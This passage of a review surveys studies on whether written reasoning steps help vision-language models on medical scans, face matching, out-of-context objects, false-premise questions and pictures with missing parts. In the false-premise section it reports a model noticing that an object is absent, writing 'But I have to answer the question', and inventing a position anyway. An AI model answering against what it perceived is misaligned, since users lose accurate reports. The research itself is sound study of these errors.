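Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to perception. Before a model can reason about a scan in words, it has to describe what the scan shows. It may describe a subtle lesion vaguely or wrongly, and its later steps then build on that description. To test this, they used SLAKE, the only one of the five sets that marks the relevant region of each image, and gave four of the models the coordinates of that region and a description of the image written by a stronger medical model. With both, Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 66.2 to 84.5 when reasoning in steps and from 71.9 to 84.4 when answering directly,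 which removed the gap. InternVL3-8B and Lingshu-7B showed the same pattern. Hulu-Med-7B improved by almost 15 points with written steps but stayed well below its direct answers.

This supports the perception explanation, but a good description may contain the answer. If so, the model only has to read it, and one would expect the two conditions to converge for that reason alone. Supplying the wrong region and description made the step-by-step answers much worse, as one would expect under either explanation.

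Another test by Wu and colleagues fits less well with the idea that written steps mainly bring in expectations. As they blurred the images more, accuracy fell more sharply with written steps than with direct answers. A model that relied more on its prior should have lost less accuracy as the images became unreadable. The written steps may have described details the blur had hidden, or ended more often without a valid answer.

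Scores fell the most for the specialised medical models, which may have little to do with visual perception. If a model was trained largely on short answers to medical questions, a prompt to reason at length moves it away from the kind of answer it was trained to give. Hulu-Med-7B's score fell by more than 23 points on two of the question sets, more than a few misread lesions would explain.

### Faces, and tasks where thinking also hurts people

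In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) suggested a way to predict where written steps would do harm. They collected six kinds of task on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they deliberate or explain themselves in words, and gave versions of them to language models and VLMs. The models are now old, so the scores are of historical interest, but one task shows clearly how visual information can be lost when it is put into words.

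In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler found that people who described a face in words were worse at recognising it afterwards. Liu and colleagues built 500 similar problems with computer-generated faces. In each, the model saw one face and had to find the same person among five candidates. All the faces in a problem matched the same description of race, gender, age group, eye colour, and hair length, colour and type. All six VLMs did worse with written steps. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 66.0% to 54.6% and Claude 3 Opus from 44.0% to 29.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by far the best, fell only from 97.8% to 94.8%. The other two models scored below the 20% expected from guessing under both prompts, often because they answered that all the pictures showed the same person.

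This may be because the written steps record only features that all five candidates share, such as brown eyes and short curly hair. The features that distinguish the candidates, such as the exact shape of a jaw, are hard to put into words, and the model can use them only by going back to the image. The same could apply to locating an object, because a sentence about its position is much less precise than the coordinates the answer requires.

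The other task with images involved two glasses of different widths. The model had to work out how much water the second glass needed for the water to reach both rims at the same tilt. People do this better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words. Written steps made no significant difference for any of the five VLMs, which scored between 31% and 42% on four-option questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had no bodily experience of tilting glasses, so there was nothing for the words to interfere with.

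Two of the four tasks without images showed large losses, so the parallel with human performance held for half of them. Liu and colleagues checked their results against 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without written steps, and found that tasks chosen using this parallel produced larger and more frequent losses than a random selection would. They do not claim that people and models think alike.

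### Gains in commercial and newer models

The evidence on the other side comes mainly from stronger models. Jin and colleagues compared six reasoning models with the ordinary models they were based on. The five open models improved only slightly on average, which Jin and colleagues attribute to training mostly on math problems. Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking gained substantially on many reasoning tasks, including 24.7 points on algorithmic puzzles.

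Written steps suit these puzzles because solving them requires keeping track of something that changes. In one, a three-by-three grid holds fresh and rotten kiwis, and the rot spreads to neighbouring fruit every minute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in thinking mode, wrote down which kiwis were rotten after each minute and correctly answered that the whole grid would be rotten after two minutes. Some of Google's gain may come from the reasoning version's different training rather than its written steps.

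Comparing a single model with its thinking mode on and off avoids that problem. *ViSTR-Bench* (July 2026), a benchmark of questions about moving scenes, reports that among recent commercial models, thinking raised GPT-5.4's score from 56.1% to 62.0% and that of ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro from 56.8% to 60.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 slipped from 55.4% to 54.7%, and MiMo-V2.5 gained very little. Models did better at describing motion and positions than at predicting what would happen next, where many scores were close to chance.

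*Game2Real-Bench* (October 2026) uses 1,400 questions to test whether skill at toy games carries over to visual reasoning about the real world. The team took more care than most to make sure that reasoning was off. They set GPT-5.6-Sol's reasoning effort to "none" and confirmed from the usage records that it had produced no reasoning tokens, whereas Kancheti and colleagues changed only the prompt for OpenAI's models. Small models can gain from reasoning too. Qwen3.5-2B, which has two billion parameters, went from 13.07 to 19.30 on the benchmark when it could reason first, although both scores are low.

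An older study, *Zero-Shot Visual Reasoning by Vision-Language Models* (Nagar, Jaiswal and Tan, 2024), tied the benefit to model size. It tested models on computer-generated scenes that require little knowledge of the world. Adding "Let's think step by step" helped only the largest text model tested, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and only marginally, while smaller models did worse with it. The text models read a complete written description of each scene, so the smaller ones' losses cannot have come from misreading an image.

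Size does not explain the whole pattern, though. In Kancheti and colleagues' table, Qwen2.5-VL lost about as much at 72 billion parameters as at 3 billion. Newer training may matter more, since Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking lost only 0.64 points at eight billion. Strong commercial models can also lose accuracy, as Gemini-3-Flash did on medical images, where it dropped five points. The results for models of around seven billion parameters from 2025 do not reliably predict how the best current models do on spatial questions, and GPT-5.4's gains on moving scenes are little evidence of how models do on medical images.

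### What a difference between two averages leaves open

An average shows the net effect of written steps but not which answers changed. If accuracy falls by three points on 100 questions, the steps may have made three correct answers wrong and corrected none, or made 16 wrong and corrected 13. In the second case, someone who could tell which questions the steps help could use them only there and gain 13 points over never using them. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's results suggest that large gains and losses do cancel out. Its average loss of 0.64 points includes a loss of 7.6 points on BLINK, a set of basic visual tests, and a gain of 5.0 on SpatialBench.

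The prompt can also lower accuracy in ways unrelated to reasoning. When Kancheti and colleagues gave the eight open reasoning models the basic prompt, which did not ask for steps, GThinker's accuracy fell from 62.52% to 39.38% because on many questions it produced blank lines until it reached its output limit. The drop is therefore weak evidence that written steps help, though it would otherwise be the strongest in the study. GThinker also lost about three points when a generic request for steps replaced the one it had trained with. Six of the other seven models did slightly better without the request, by 0.1 to 1.8 points.

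Studies can define the condition without steps differently. Wu and colleagues found that written steps helped Qwen3-VL on five general benchmarks, including BLINK and CV-Bench. Kancheti and colleagues found that steps hurt Qwen2.5-VL-7B on both, and hurt Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on BLINK. The models differ, but the prompts may matter as much. Wu and colleagues required a single word or phrase, which rules out any written reasoning. Kancheti and colleagues' basic prompt let the model write a sentence or two before choosing, and that may be enough reasoning for most spatial questions. In that case, their experiment compares long reasoning with short reasoning.

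Benchmark scores count all wrong answers the same, whether the model miscounted, misjudged a distance, never finished its chain or reported an object that was not there. Most benchmark images also show ordinary scenes, so written steps that pushed a model towards what such scenes usually contain could even raise its score. When Kancheti and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones, many chains still described scenes, but with a real photograph this error shows up only when the picture differs from what is usual.

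## Rooms and scenes that lack what one would expect to find there

To test whether a model relies on the picture or on its common-sense prior, researchers need cases where the scene suggests one answer but the object shows another. Some researchers alter photographs, for instance by replacing the laptop on an office desk with something that doesn't belong there. Others leave the photographs unchanged and choose questions whose correct answers are unexpected for the scene. Both methods differ from asking whether a single object lacks a part, such as a bicycle's handlebars.

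### Choosing questions that go against the scene

*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) uses unedited photographs and begins with two mistakes by OpenAI's GPT-5. In a picture of an office with a train in it, GPT-5 identified the computer mouse but missed the prominent train. In a picture of a baseball field with no ball in view, it correctly answered that there was no car but reported a sports ball.

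Li and colleagues divide each picture into the region that holds the object, or would hold it, and the surroundings. A clear view of the region should be enough to tell whether the object is there. If the region is small or ambiguous, the surroundings count for more, much as the prior about kitchens did in the dark photograph.

The first test used 50 questions from POPE, an older benchmark that asks whether a named object is in a photograph. The photographs and correct answers ("yes" or "no") stayed the same, but the object in each question changed. A question about a baseball bat became one about a vehicle, which was also present but had less to do with baseball. For a rural scene that contained only a cow, a question about a truck became one about a sheep.

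GPT-5's balanced accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, and that of three open models fell from 96–98% to 56–60%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of a model's accuracy on cases where the object is present and on cases where it is absent, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. GPT-5's F1, a related score that Li and colleagues emphasise, fell from 100 to about 61.

These drops probably exaggerate the problem. The team wrote the new questions by hand, and the 50 original questions were unusually easy, judging by GPT-5's score of only 88.6% on POPE as a whole. The new objects may also be harder to see, since a vehicle at the edge of a baseball field can be tiny and a cow looks somewhat like a sheep.

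The full benchmark, ORIC-Bench, has 2,000 questions about 1,000 images from COCO, a standard collection of labelled everyday photographs. A program wrote the questions in two ways:

- For objects that are present but unlikely, the program ranked the labelled objects in a picture by size. It treated the larger half as the scene and the smaller half as candidates. GPT-5 then read the names of the larger objects, without seeing the picture, and guessed whether each candidate was there. The candidates it guessed were absent became questions with the answer "yes".
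- For objects that are absent but likely, the program found a photograph that closely resembled the first one. CLIP then rated how well that photograph matched sentences such as "an image contains an oven", for objects that were not there. The highest-scoring objects became questions with the answer "no". In one illustration, an oven scored 57, a microwave 22 and a spoon 16.

GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 78.8% on ORIC-Bench, about ten points below its score on POPE. The best of the 18 VLMs, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 79.6% on ORIC-Bench and 88.0% on POPE.

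The supplement to *ORIC* separates the effects of the two selection methods by comparing each with random selection of objects. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Present, random | Present, unlikely | Absent, random | Absent, likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.53 | 71.92 | 96.12 | 84.45 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.95 | 74.28 | 97.15 | 83.90 |
| InternVL3-9B | 80.88 | 68.83 | 97.83 | 81.75 |
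| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 95.50 | 91.60 | 85.50 | 53.05 |

Both methods made the questions harder for all three VLMs. GPT-5 helped choose the unlikely objects, which could have put it at a disadvantage, but its performance on them dropped about as much as the other models' did.

Some of the VLMs' false reports may come from a misleading resemblance and not from an expectation about the scene. Grounding DINO, in the last row, is an object detector that matches regions of an image to names and does not reason in words. It still lost 32 points on the likely absent objects, far more than any VLM in the table. CLIP also matches pictures to words, so the objects it picked probably often resemble something in the photograph.

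Object size is another possible confound, because small objects make up 45% of the objects present in ORIC-Bench and 28% of those in POPE. But size does not explain the whole drop, since GPT-5 found 94.3% of the large objects in POPE and only 84.3% of those in ORIC-Bench.

Li and colleagues also checked 300 questions by hand. Six had errors, such as a wrong label. The object clearly conflicted with the scene in 169, and the other 125 were borderline, so the benchmark may understate how much a strong violation hurts performance.

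To see what kind of expectation misled the models, researchers examined 100 questions that each of the three best models got wrong under all four wordings tested. Expectations based on the scene as a whole explained 23 to 25 of each model's errors, objects that tend to appear together explained 14 to 19, and sets that seemed to lack one piece explained 8 to 11. Together, these categories cover only half of each model's 100 errors.

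### Written steps and tuning on the same questions

Li and colleagues compared answers with and without written steps for only one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Adding "Let's think step-by-step" lowered its balanced accuracy from 79.6% to 78.5%. The model found almost the same share of the unlikely objects (74.7% with the instruction, 74.6% without) but correctly rejected fewer of the likely objects that were absent (82.3%, down from 84.7%).

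That is 24 more false reports per 1,000 questions. One would expect an increase if the reasoning steps bring in what the scene usually contains, but this one is small and comes from a single model. The ordinary prompt also told the model only to answer from the image and did not forbid an explanation, so the two conditions may have been fairly similar.

The team then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions made by the same method from other COCO photographs. The model had to write its reasoning before answering "yes" or "no". It earned one point for the correct answer and one for the correct format, whether or not its reasoning was true.

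After training, balanced accuracy rose to 82.9%. The model rejected 89.8% of the objects that were likely but absent and found 75.9% of those that were unlikely but present. It wrote out its reasoning and still beat the original model under both prompts, so written reasoning does not necessarily make these errors worse.

Most of the gain came from the model rejecting more objects. The training questions were built the same way as the test questions, in which an object that fits the scene well is usually absent, so the model may have learned to distrust such objects instead of looking more carefully. Some of the improvement carried over to other benchmarks. On 200 questions from AMBER, which asks about objects, their properties and their relations, F1 rose from 87.5 to 90.5. On 200 from HallusionBench, which uses figures and optical illusions, it hardly changed (69.4 to 69.8). Li and colleagues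 note that 600 training questions is a small number and that the benchmark covers only yes-or-no questions, mostly about COCO images.

### What one object suggests about a room

A model can have expectations about a scene only if it has learned which objects go with which places. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, measured how much of this knowledge a single object evokes. They took photographs of eight kinds of scene, such as kitchens, bathrooms and forests, and covered everything except one object with grey. They then asked two VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-13B and InternVL3.5-14B, which of the eight scenes the object came from.

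Both models got about 97% right with the whole photograph. LLaVA got 58.6% and InternVL 53.4% from one object, well above the 12.5% expected from guessing. When Vilas and colleagues also accepted other scenes in which the object appears, both models scored about 85%. The models therefore usually named a plausible scene from a single object, though not always the correct one.

Two probabilities predicted which objects would work:

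- frequency = P(object | scene), the share of kitchens, for instance, that contain the object
- specificity = P(scene | object), the share of pictures with the object that are kitchens

How often an object appears in a type of scene can differ a lot from how specific it is to that scene. Most kitchens may have a chair, but seeing a chair does little to identify the room. Specificity was the better predictor of correct answers, and an increase of one standard deviation roughly doubled the odds of naming the right scene.

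Inferring a living room from its furniture relies on that furniture being rare in other rooms, while inferring an oven from a kitchen relies on most kitchens having one. Both inferences use the same knowledge of what occurs together.

Seeing the rest of the scene did not always help the models identify the object itself. LLaVA chose the right name from eight options 62% of the time with the full photograph and 71% with the object alone. InternVL did better with the full photograph (91%) than with the object alone (76%).

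InternVL's gain may have come from using the scene to choose an answer rather than from recognising objects better. The seven wrong options were typical of the seven other kinds of scene, so if the photograph showed a kitchen, a model could often pick the one option that belonged in a kitchen without identifying the object. This strategy works in an ordinary kitchen but fails when the object is out of place.

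### Putting the wrong object in the scene

Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, tested what happens when an object is out of place. They erased an object from a COCO photograph and used an image generator to put another in its place. They chose replacements with low, medium or high relatedness to the scene by comparing the words for the object and the scene in a database of word meanings. As a control, they also replaced some objects with another of the same kind, such as a laptop with a different laptop. They then asked six VLMs to name the object inside a marked box.

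The models named about 80% of the objects correctly in the original photographs and in the control pictures. Accuracy was about 50% for replacements that suited the scene and about 40% for less related ones. Most of the drop therefore came from changing the kind of object, even to one that suited the scene. The replacements may have been rarer things with less obvious names. The scoring was also strict, rejecting "truck" for a car, though it accepted "car door".

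In a second manipulation, which gives better evidence about the scene's effect, Merlo and colleagues added random visual noise to the object, its surroundings or the whole picture. When the object did not belong in the scene, accuracy rose steadily as they hid more of the surroundings, which suggests that the scene had been distracting the models.

When the object belonged in the scene, the surroundings helped the models identify it despite poor visibility. With moderate noise over the object, the models still named about half of the objects in the original photographs and in the control pictures, but almost none of the other replacements. Their correct answers also moved closer to what the scene suggested. This agrees with the banana experiment by Xie and Alanwar, in which the name of the fruit mattered more as its colour faded.

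Image generation can leave traces that make an object stand out, so Merlo and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on VISIONS, a set of 1,136 indoor photographs in which researchers had physically placed objects that did or did not belong. They used one small model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, and found similar trends. When naming an object, the model gave the most attention (the weight placed on that part of the image) to objects that fit the scene least. This held even when it got the name wrong, so the model may have detected that something was odd without being able to identify it.

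Neither study tested the effect of reasoning. Merlo and colleagues told the models to answer with only the object's name, and Vilas and colleagues gave them a list of options. Their results show that scene knowledge influences answers even when the model writes no reasoning steps.

### Objects that often appear together

These expectations probably come from the training data, in which some objects regularly appear together. Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) suggest this explanation in *What's in Common?* for errors on a task where the model sees two scenes, each with three to seven objects, and has to pick from a list every object that appears in both. Ross and colleagues took new photographs and generated other scenes with a game engine, so the models could not have seen the pictures in training.

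Models could usually tell whether an object was in a single picture, but on the two-picture task the best of them, GPT-4o, got only 35% exactly right. Models picked at least one wrong object in 53% of cases, and did so more often when the scene contained similar objects.

This does not establish that co-occurrence in training causes the errors, because similar objects are also easier to mistake for each other. The team also counted every wrongly picked object as a hallucination, even one that was in the first picture but not the second, which may instead be a failure of comparison. The reasoning models scored below GPT-4o, but they differ from it in other ways besides reasoning, and the prompt allowed every model to think step by step.

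Outside knowledge may also help a model recognise that something is wrong with a scene. *Challenging and enhancing the reasoning capacity* (2026) reports that 15 models did much worse than people at identifying and explaining images that violate their context, and that giving models relevant external knowledge improved their answers.

### Questions that take an absent object for granted

The clearest test of reasoning is to change what the question assumes. In 1975, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed that people are more likely to report having seen an object if an earlier question assumed it was there. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar effect in VLMs.

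Wang and colleagues started with 258 COCO photographs. For each one, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus picked a clearly visible object and a look-alike that was not in the picture. In one photograph, a person on a bench holds a newspaper, and the look-alike is a magazine. The researchers then asked four questions about every photograph. Two asked whether an object was there. The other two had a false premise, since they asked for the position or size of something absent, and the right response was to point out that it was absent or decline to answer.

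They ran five models with and without reasoning. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with an example of each type of question.

| Example question | What it asks about | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | Visible object | 97.98 | 97.67 |
| Is the magazine in the image? | Absent look-alike | 79.30 | 81.24 |
| Is the television mainly in the upper half or the lower half? | Unrelated absent object, taken for granted | 84.65 | 74.42 |
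| Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half? | Absent look-alike, taken for granted | 60.93 | 40.16 |

Reasoning made almost no difference when the question asked whether the look-alike was there, but it lowered accuracy by about 21 points when the question assumed it was. The photographs and look-alikes were the same in both cases, so the drop came from combining reasoning with the false premise.

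The two-point rise in the second row is not good evidence that reasoning helps. It came from the two Qwen3-VL models, whose "reasoning" versions were trained separately. The three commercial models, Qwen3.5-Plus and two from ByteDance's Seed series, averaged 80.6% without reasoning and 79.7% with it.

All five models lost at least 14 points on the last type of question. Qwen3.5-Plus fell furthest, from 74.8% to 36.8%, and the other four lost about 16 points on average. Results for the unrelated absent objects were less consistent. Qwen3.5-Plus lost 31 points, while Qwen3-VL-8B gained almost six.

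### How the reasoning follows the premise

Wang and colleagues give two chains of thought written by Qwen3.5-Plus. In the first, the model looked for the magazine and described what it saw as "a newspaper or a large magazine". Without settling which it was, it located the paper on the person's lap and answered that the magazine was in the lower half.

The first chain looks like the double counting in the kitchen example. A question about where the magazine is provides some evidence that there is one, because people seldom ask where absent things are. The picture was ambiguous, and the chain started from the premise that there was a magazine, then treated the newspaper as further support for it.

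The second chain went wrong in a different way, giving a false answer despite correct perception. The question was whether a licence plate was to the left or right of a street sign, but there was no licence plate. The model detected this, wrote "But I have to answer the question", considered which other sign the user might have mistaken for a plate, and answered "right".

Two examples cannot show which failure is more common, but other results suggest that models often had the information they needed. More than two thirds of the errors on the last type of question involved a look-alike that the same model had correctly called absent when asked directly. Wang and colleagues had another model sort these errors by cause, and the most common cause was treating the visible object as evidence for the absent one.

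The difference between the question types suggests that written reasoning steps build on whatever the question presupposes. When asked "Is the magazine in the image?", a model that reasons will consider whether the magazine is there, because "no" is a possible answer. "Upper half or lower half?" presupposes that the magazine is there, so the model uses its steps to choose a half. Reasoning models may be especially prone to this because their training often rewards them for reaching an answer to problems that have one, although Wang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

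The two Seed models let the user set how much they reason, from minimal to high, and neither improved consistently at higher settings.

### How far to trust the false-premise result

A model chose the object pairs, so some could be wrong. One person checked a sample and found that 113 of 114 objects listed as absent were absent, and 41 of 43 listed as visible were visible. The more serious problem is that the benchmark counts some reasonable answers as errors. For example, if a picture shows one newspaper and someone asks where the magazine is, they probably mean the newspaper, so "in the lower half" is a helpful reply.

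A model, Qwen3.5-Flash, also did the grading. It agreed with the human checker on 95.5% of a sample of 200 answers, and on 92% for the last type of question. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini regrade only the answers given without reasoning. The overall averages changed little, but Seed-2.0-Lite's score on the last type of question fell from 68.6% to 54.3%, because the model often pointed out that the object was missing and then gave a position anyway. Changing the judge lowered its score almost as much as reasoning did (68.6% to 52.3%). Having a second judge grade the reasoning answers would show how much of the 21-point average loss depends on the grading of such mixed replies. It probably would not remove the loss, because the loss is large and every model shows it.

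In the benchmark, the magazine is plausible because it looks like the newspaper and the question mentions it, while the missing oven in the kitchen example is plausible because of the room. *ORIC* tests expectations that come from the room, but it asks only whether an object is present and makes a single comparison of written steps. None of these studies asked the same models, with and without reasoning, whether the oven is to the left of the sink in a kitchen with no oven.

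If the models can usually detect that the look-alike is absent, asking whether an object is there before asking where it is should prevent many of these errors. Wang and colleagues leave methods for checking the premise to future work.

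## Objects with a part removed or altered

The common-sense prior is stronger for the parts of a familiar object than for the contents of a room, because bicycles lack handlebars even less often than kitchens lack ovens. A model that relies on this prior will be wrong only when the object has been changed. Researchers have deliberately changed objects in pictures, for example by erasing a spout, adding a fifth leg or making a chair float, and compared models' answers with those for a normal version of the same picture.

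### One essential part removed from a photograph

Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, took 175 photographs from Wikimedia Commons and removed a part that the object needs to work, such as a kettle's spout, a bicycle's handlebar or a mug's handle. They edited many of the photographs several times, removing a different part each time, which produced 452 pictures covering 387 kinds of part. They made 64% of the edits with Google's image generator Nano Banana 2 and the rest with a manual eraser.

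They showed each model one picture at a time and asked whether the named part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The models also answered the same question about the unedited photographs. A correct answer there shows that the model knows the part's name and can find it at that size and angle.

Three people answered the same questions without knowing which pictures had been edited. They chose "not visible" on 97.6% of the edited pictures and were right on every original. The human score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers redid the 21 of the 452 edits that at least two of the three people misjudged or rated as obviously fake.

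In early October 2026, Luo and colleagues put the questions to nine models released that year. The table shows five of them, including the best and the worst. The last two columns come from a second test, explained in the next subsection, that included a detector report. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Originals: correct | Edited: "not visible" | Edited, report before the question | Edited, report after a first answer |
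|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1 | 70.1 | 74.8 | 76.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5 | 54.2 | 55.3 | 61.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8 | 46.9 | 52.4 | 62.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.5 | 45.1 | 55.5 | 75.0 |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 57.7 |
| Average of all nine | 97.3 | 50.6 | 57.7 | 66.1 |

All nine models answered correctly on 94 to 100% of the original pictures and reported the part as missing on 40 to 70% of the edited ones. Their wrong answers on the edited pictures were more often "clearly visible" than "hard to see". GPT-6.1 Sol called the missing part clearly visible in 35.6% of the edited pictures and hard to see in 17.5%.

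All nine models missed the same 73 items, or 16% of the total. If their errors had been independent, one would expect fewer than one such item, so something about these pictures misleads every model. The cause could be a strong shared expectation or a gap that is easy to overlook. For each of the 73, most annotators saw that the part was missing, after about four seconds per picture on average.

Naming the part in the question might suggest that it is there, so the researchers also asked five of the models to list every part they could see, without naming any. A model that overlooks parts in general would also leave the removed part off its list, so they subtracted the rate at which each model omitted parts that were present. The corrected detection rates were 66.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 61.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 51.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol. These are close to the rates in the table, and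 the five models ranked in the same order. Naming the part therefore explains little of the models' failure to notice missing parts. In PVFH-Bench, by contrast, accuracy fell when the question assumed that an absent object was present.

The nine-model test prompted every model to write a brief visual justification before choosing an option. Because the test had no condition without this reasoning, the results show how often models make this mistake when they justify their answers, but not whether writing the justification contributes to it.

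Luo and colleagues tested three object detectors, which write no text, and found the same mistake in two of them. At its usual confidence threshold, Grounding DINO reported the part in 90.0% of the original pictures and 89.2% of the edited ones, so its output barely depended on whether the part was there. OWLv2 did slightly better, at 85.8% and 74.1%. YOLOE instead missed parts that were present, finding them in only 16.6% of the originals.

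### Telling the model that the part was not found

The detector report in the second test was a fixed message. It named the part and gave the result as "NOT DETECTED" with a confidence of 0.03. No detector had run, but the message was true for every edited picture.

When the message came before the question, the average rate of "not visible" answers rose from 50.6% to 57.7%. In the other version, the model answered first. A new request then repeated the picture, quoted the model's answer and justification in full, added the message and asked the model to reconsider. This raised the average to 66.1%, and every model did better this way than when the message came first.

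Even so, the models kept many of their wrong answers after reading the report. Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept 84.5%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 80.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol 67.9%. Kimi K2.5 kept the smallest share, 43.5%.

The models did better with their own false justification in front of them, whereas the older snowballing experiments found that false statements earlier in a conversation lead to more false answers. However, the later request also told the models to reconsider, and nobody tested the quoted answer without that instruction. The researchers also never attached the message to an unedited photograph, where it would be false. Some of the gain may come from the models deferring to the message, in which case a faulty detector would cause new errors.

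### One model with and without reasoning

Luo and colleagues compared answers with and without reasoning for only one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which they could run on their own computers. For the immediate answers, they dropped the request for reasoning and wrote the start of the reply themselves, so the model only had to give the number of its choice. The table gives the results on 179 pairs of pictures, in per cent.

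| | Edited: "not visible" (correct) | Originals: "not visible" (false alarm) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 37.4 | 5.6 | 65.9 |
| Answer after reasoning | 27.9 | 2.8 | 62.6 |

With reasoning, the model answered "present" more often on both edited and unedited pictures. It noticed the missing part in 17 fewer edited pictures but also raised five fewer false alarms, so balanced accuracy fell by only 3.3 points.

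These numbers can be read in the same way as the kitchen example. The odds of "not visible" fell from 0.60 to 0.39 on the edited pictures and from about 0.06 to 0.03 on the originals. The odds on edited pictures were therefore about 10 times those on originals before reasoning and 13 times afterwards. If the reasoning had made the model ignore the picture, that ratio would have shrunk. The result is roughly what one would expect if the written steps gave extra weight to the expectation that the part is there and left the model's use of the picture about the same. However, the false-alarm figures come from only ten and five photographs, so the ratios are rough, and a general reluctance to deny what a question mentions would produce a similar pattern.

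Answering "present" more often works well for ordinary photographs. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 pictures lack the part. At these rates, the immediate answer would be wrong about 62 times and the reasoned answer about 35 times. Most of these errors would be false alarms on the 990 normal pictures. But the reasoned answer would miss seven of the ten missing parts, compared with six for the immediate answer. It would therefore score higher on an ordinary benchmark but be less useful to someone inspecting wheelchairs for missing wheels.

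The wording of the prompt mattered more than the presence of reasoning. On all 452 pairs, Qwen3-VL-8B noticed 29.4% of the missing parts with the standard prompt, which asks for a justification. With a prompt that described the model as "a careful visual inspector" and told it to think step by step, detection rose to 45.6% and false alarms rose from 2.9% to 7.5%. Both prompts ask for reasoning, so the 9.5-point loss in the table reflects only one way of asking for it. The new prompt changed both the role and the instruction, and either could account for the gain.

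### What a probe found inside the model

A model might fail to detect that a spout is missing, or it might detect this and still answer as if the spout were there. To look for a difference between these cases, Luo and colleagues examined the hidden state of Qwen3-VL-8B, the list of numbers that each of its 36 layers computes for each token. They used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its reply.

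They then compressed the list to 256 numbers and fitted a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They chose the weights so that edited pictures would get high totals and originals low ones, and tested the probe on photographs not used in the fitting. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edited picture gets a higher total than a randomly chosen original. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

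The probe scored between 0.89 and 0.94 from the second layer to the last. The model's immediate answer, ranked by the probability it gave to "not visible", scored 0.82. The hidden state therefore contains information that separates the two sets of pictures better than the answer does. The model may detect that the part is missing and fail to report it, but these scores alone do not establish that.

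However, the probe learned to tell edited pictures from originals, which does not require detecting a missing part. The image generator redrew many of the pictures and changed their resolution, and such edits can leave faint traces throughout an image. Two results suggest that the probe detected these traces. It scored 0.87 after a single layer, which seems early for the model to have recognized that a kettle lacks a spout. And when the researchers fitted probes to the visual tokens instead, a probe on an area far from the missing part did about as well (0.734) as one on the area where the part had been (0.727). A better test would include pictures edited in the same way but with every part still in place. The researchers name such controlled comparisons as the next step.

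The researchers also steered the model by changing its hidden state while it was working. They subtracted the average state for originals from the average state for edited pictures and added a multiple of the difference at layer 27 for every picture. At the strongest setting, the model with reasoning noticed 65.2% of the missing parts instead of 27.9%, false alarms rose from 2.8% to 21.8%, and balanced accuracy rose from 62.6% to 71.7%. Because the added numbers were the same for every picture, they could not help the model distinguish pictures with a missing part and only made "not visible" a more likely answer overall. Balanced accuracy improved because the model had been answering "present" too often for a test in which half the pictures have something missing. Steering with the probe's own weights at the same layer left the reasoned answer almost unchanged. This is consistent with the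 concern that the probe detects something the answer does not depend on, although the same weights did shift the immediate answer when added at layer 18.

### Extra legs, extra stripes and altered illusions

For *ROME*, Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2023) generated 1,563 pictures that defy common sense, such as a goldfish lying on a table next to its empty bowl, and asked six models yes-or-no questions about them. The models recognised the objects in 91 to 98% of the pictures, but they answered both questions about the odd colour, shape, material, size or position correctly in only 0.13 to 63.72%. The lowest figure, LLaVA's, is a poor measure of common sense because only 39% of its answers began with "yes" or "no", as the scoring required. The test did not compare answers with and without reasoning, and all six models are long out of date.

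*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pictures with an added part, such as an extra leg on an animal, an extra stripe on the Adidas logo or an extra row on a chessboard, and asked questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five leading models of 2025 answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered ones and 2.12% on the altered animals. In 75.7% of cases, they gave the usual answer, such as four legs for a puma with five.

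Recognising the object seems to trigger the error. When the researchers removed the background or the rest of the object from the altered pictures, average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of usual answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. Telling the models to double-check or to rely only on the image helped only slightly.

Recognising an optical illusion had helped GPT-4.1 with the checker shadow, and the study also tested whether it misleads a model when the picture has changed. Vo and colleagues altered six other classic illusions so that the usual answer was wrong, for instance by using circles of different sizes in an illusion where equal circles normally look unequal. GPT-4.1 was right on 92.2% of the original illusions and 5.1% of the altered ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 91.7% and 9.1%.

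The three reasoning models averaged 18.3% on the altered pictures, against 15.2% for the other two models. The whole gap comes from chessboards with a missing or replaced piece, where the reasoning models counted the pieces correctly 27 to 44% of the time and the others about 9%. On animal legs, the best model was GPT-4.1, which does not reason by default, with 9.5%. A model can count the pieces on a chessboard square by square and record the count in its chain of thought, but an animal is easier to recognise at a glance, and recognising it supplies the usual number of legs.

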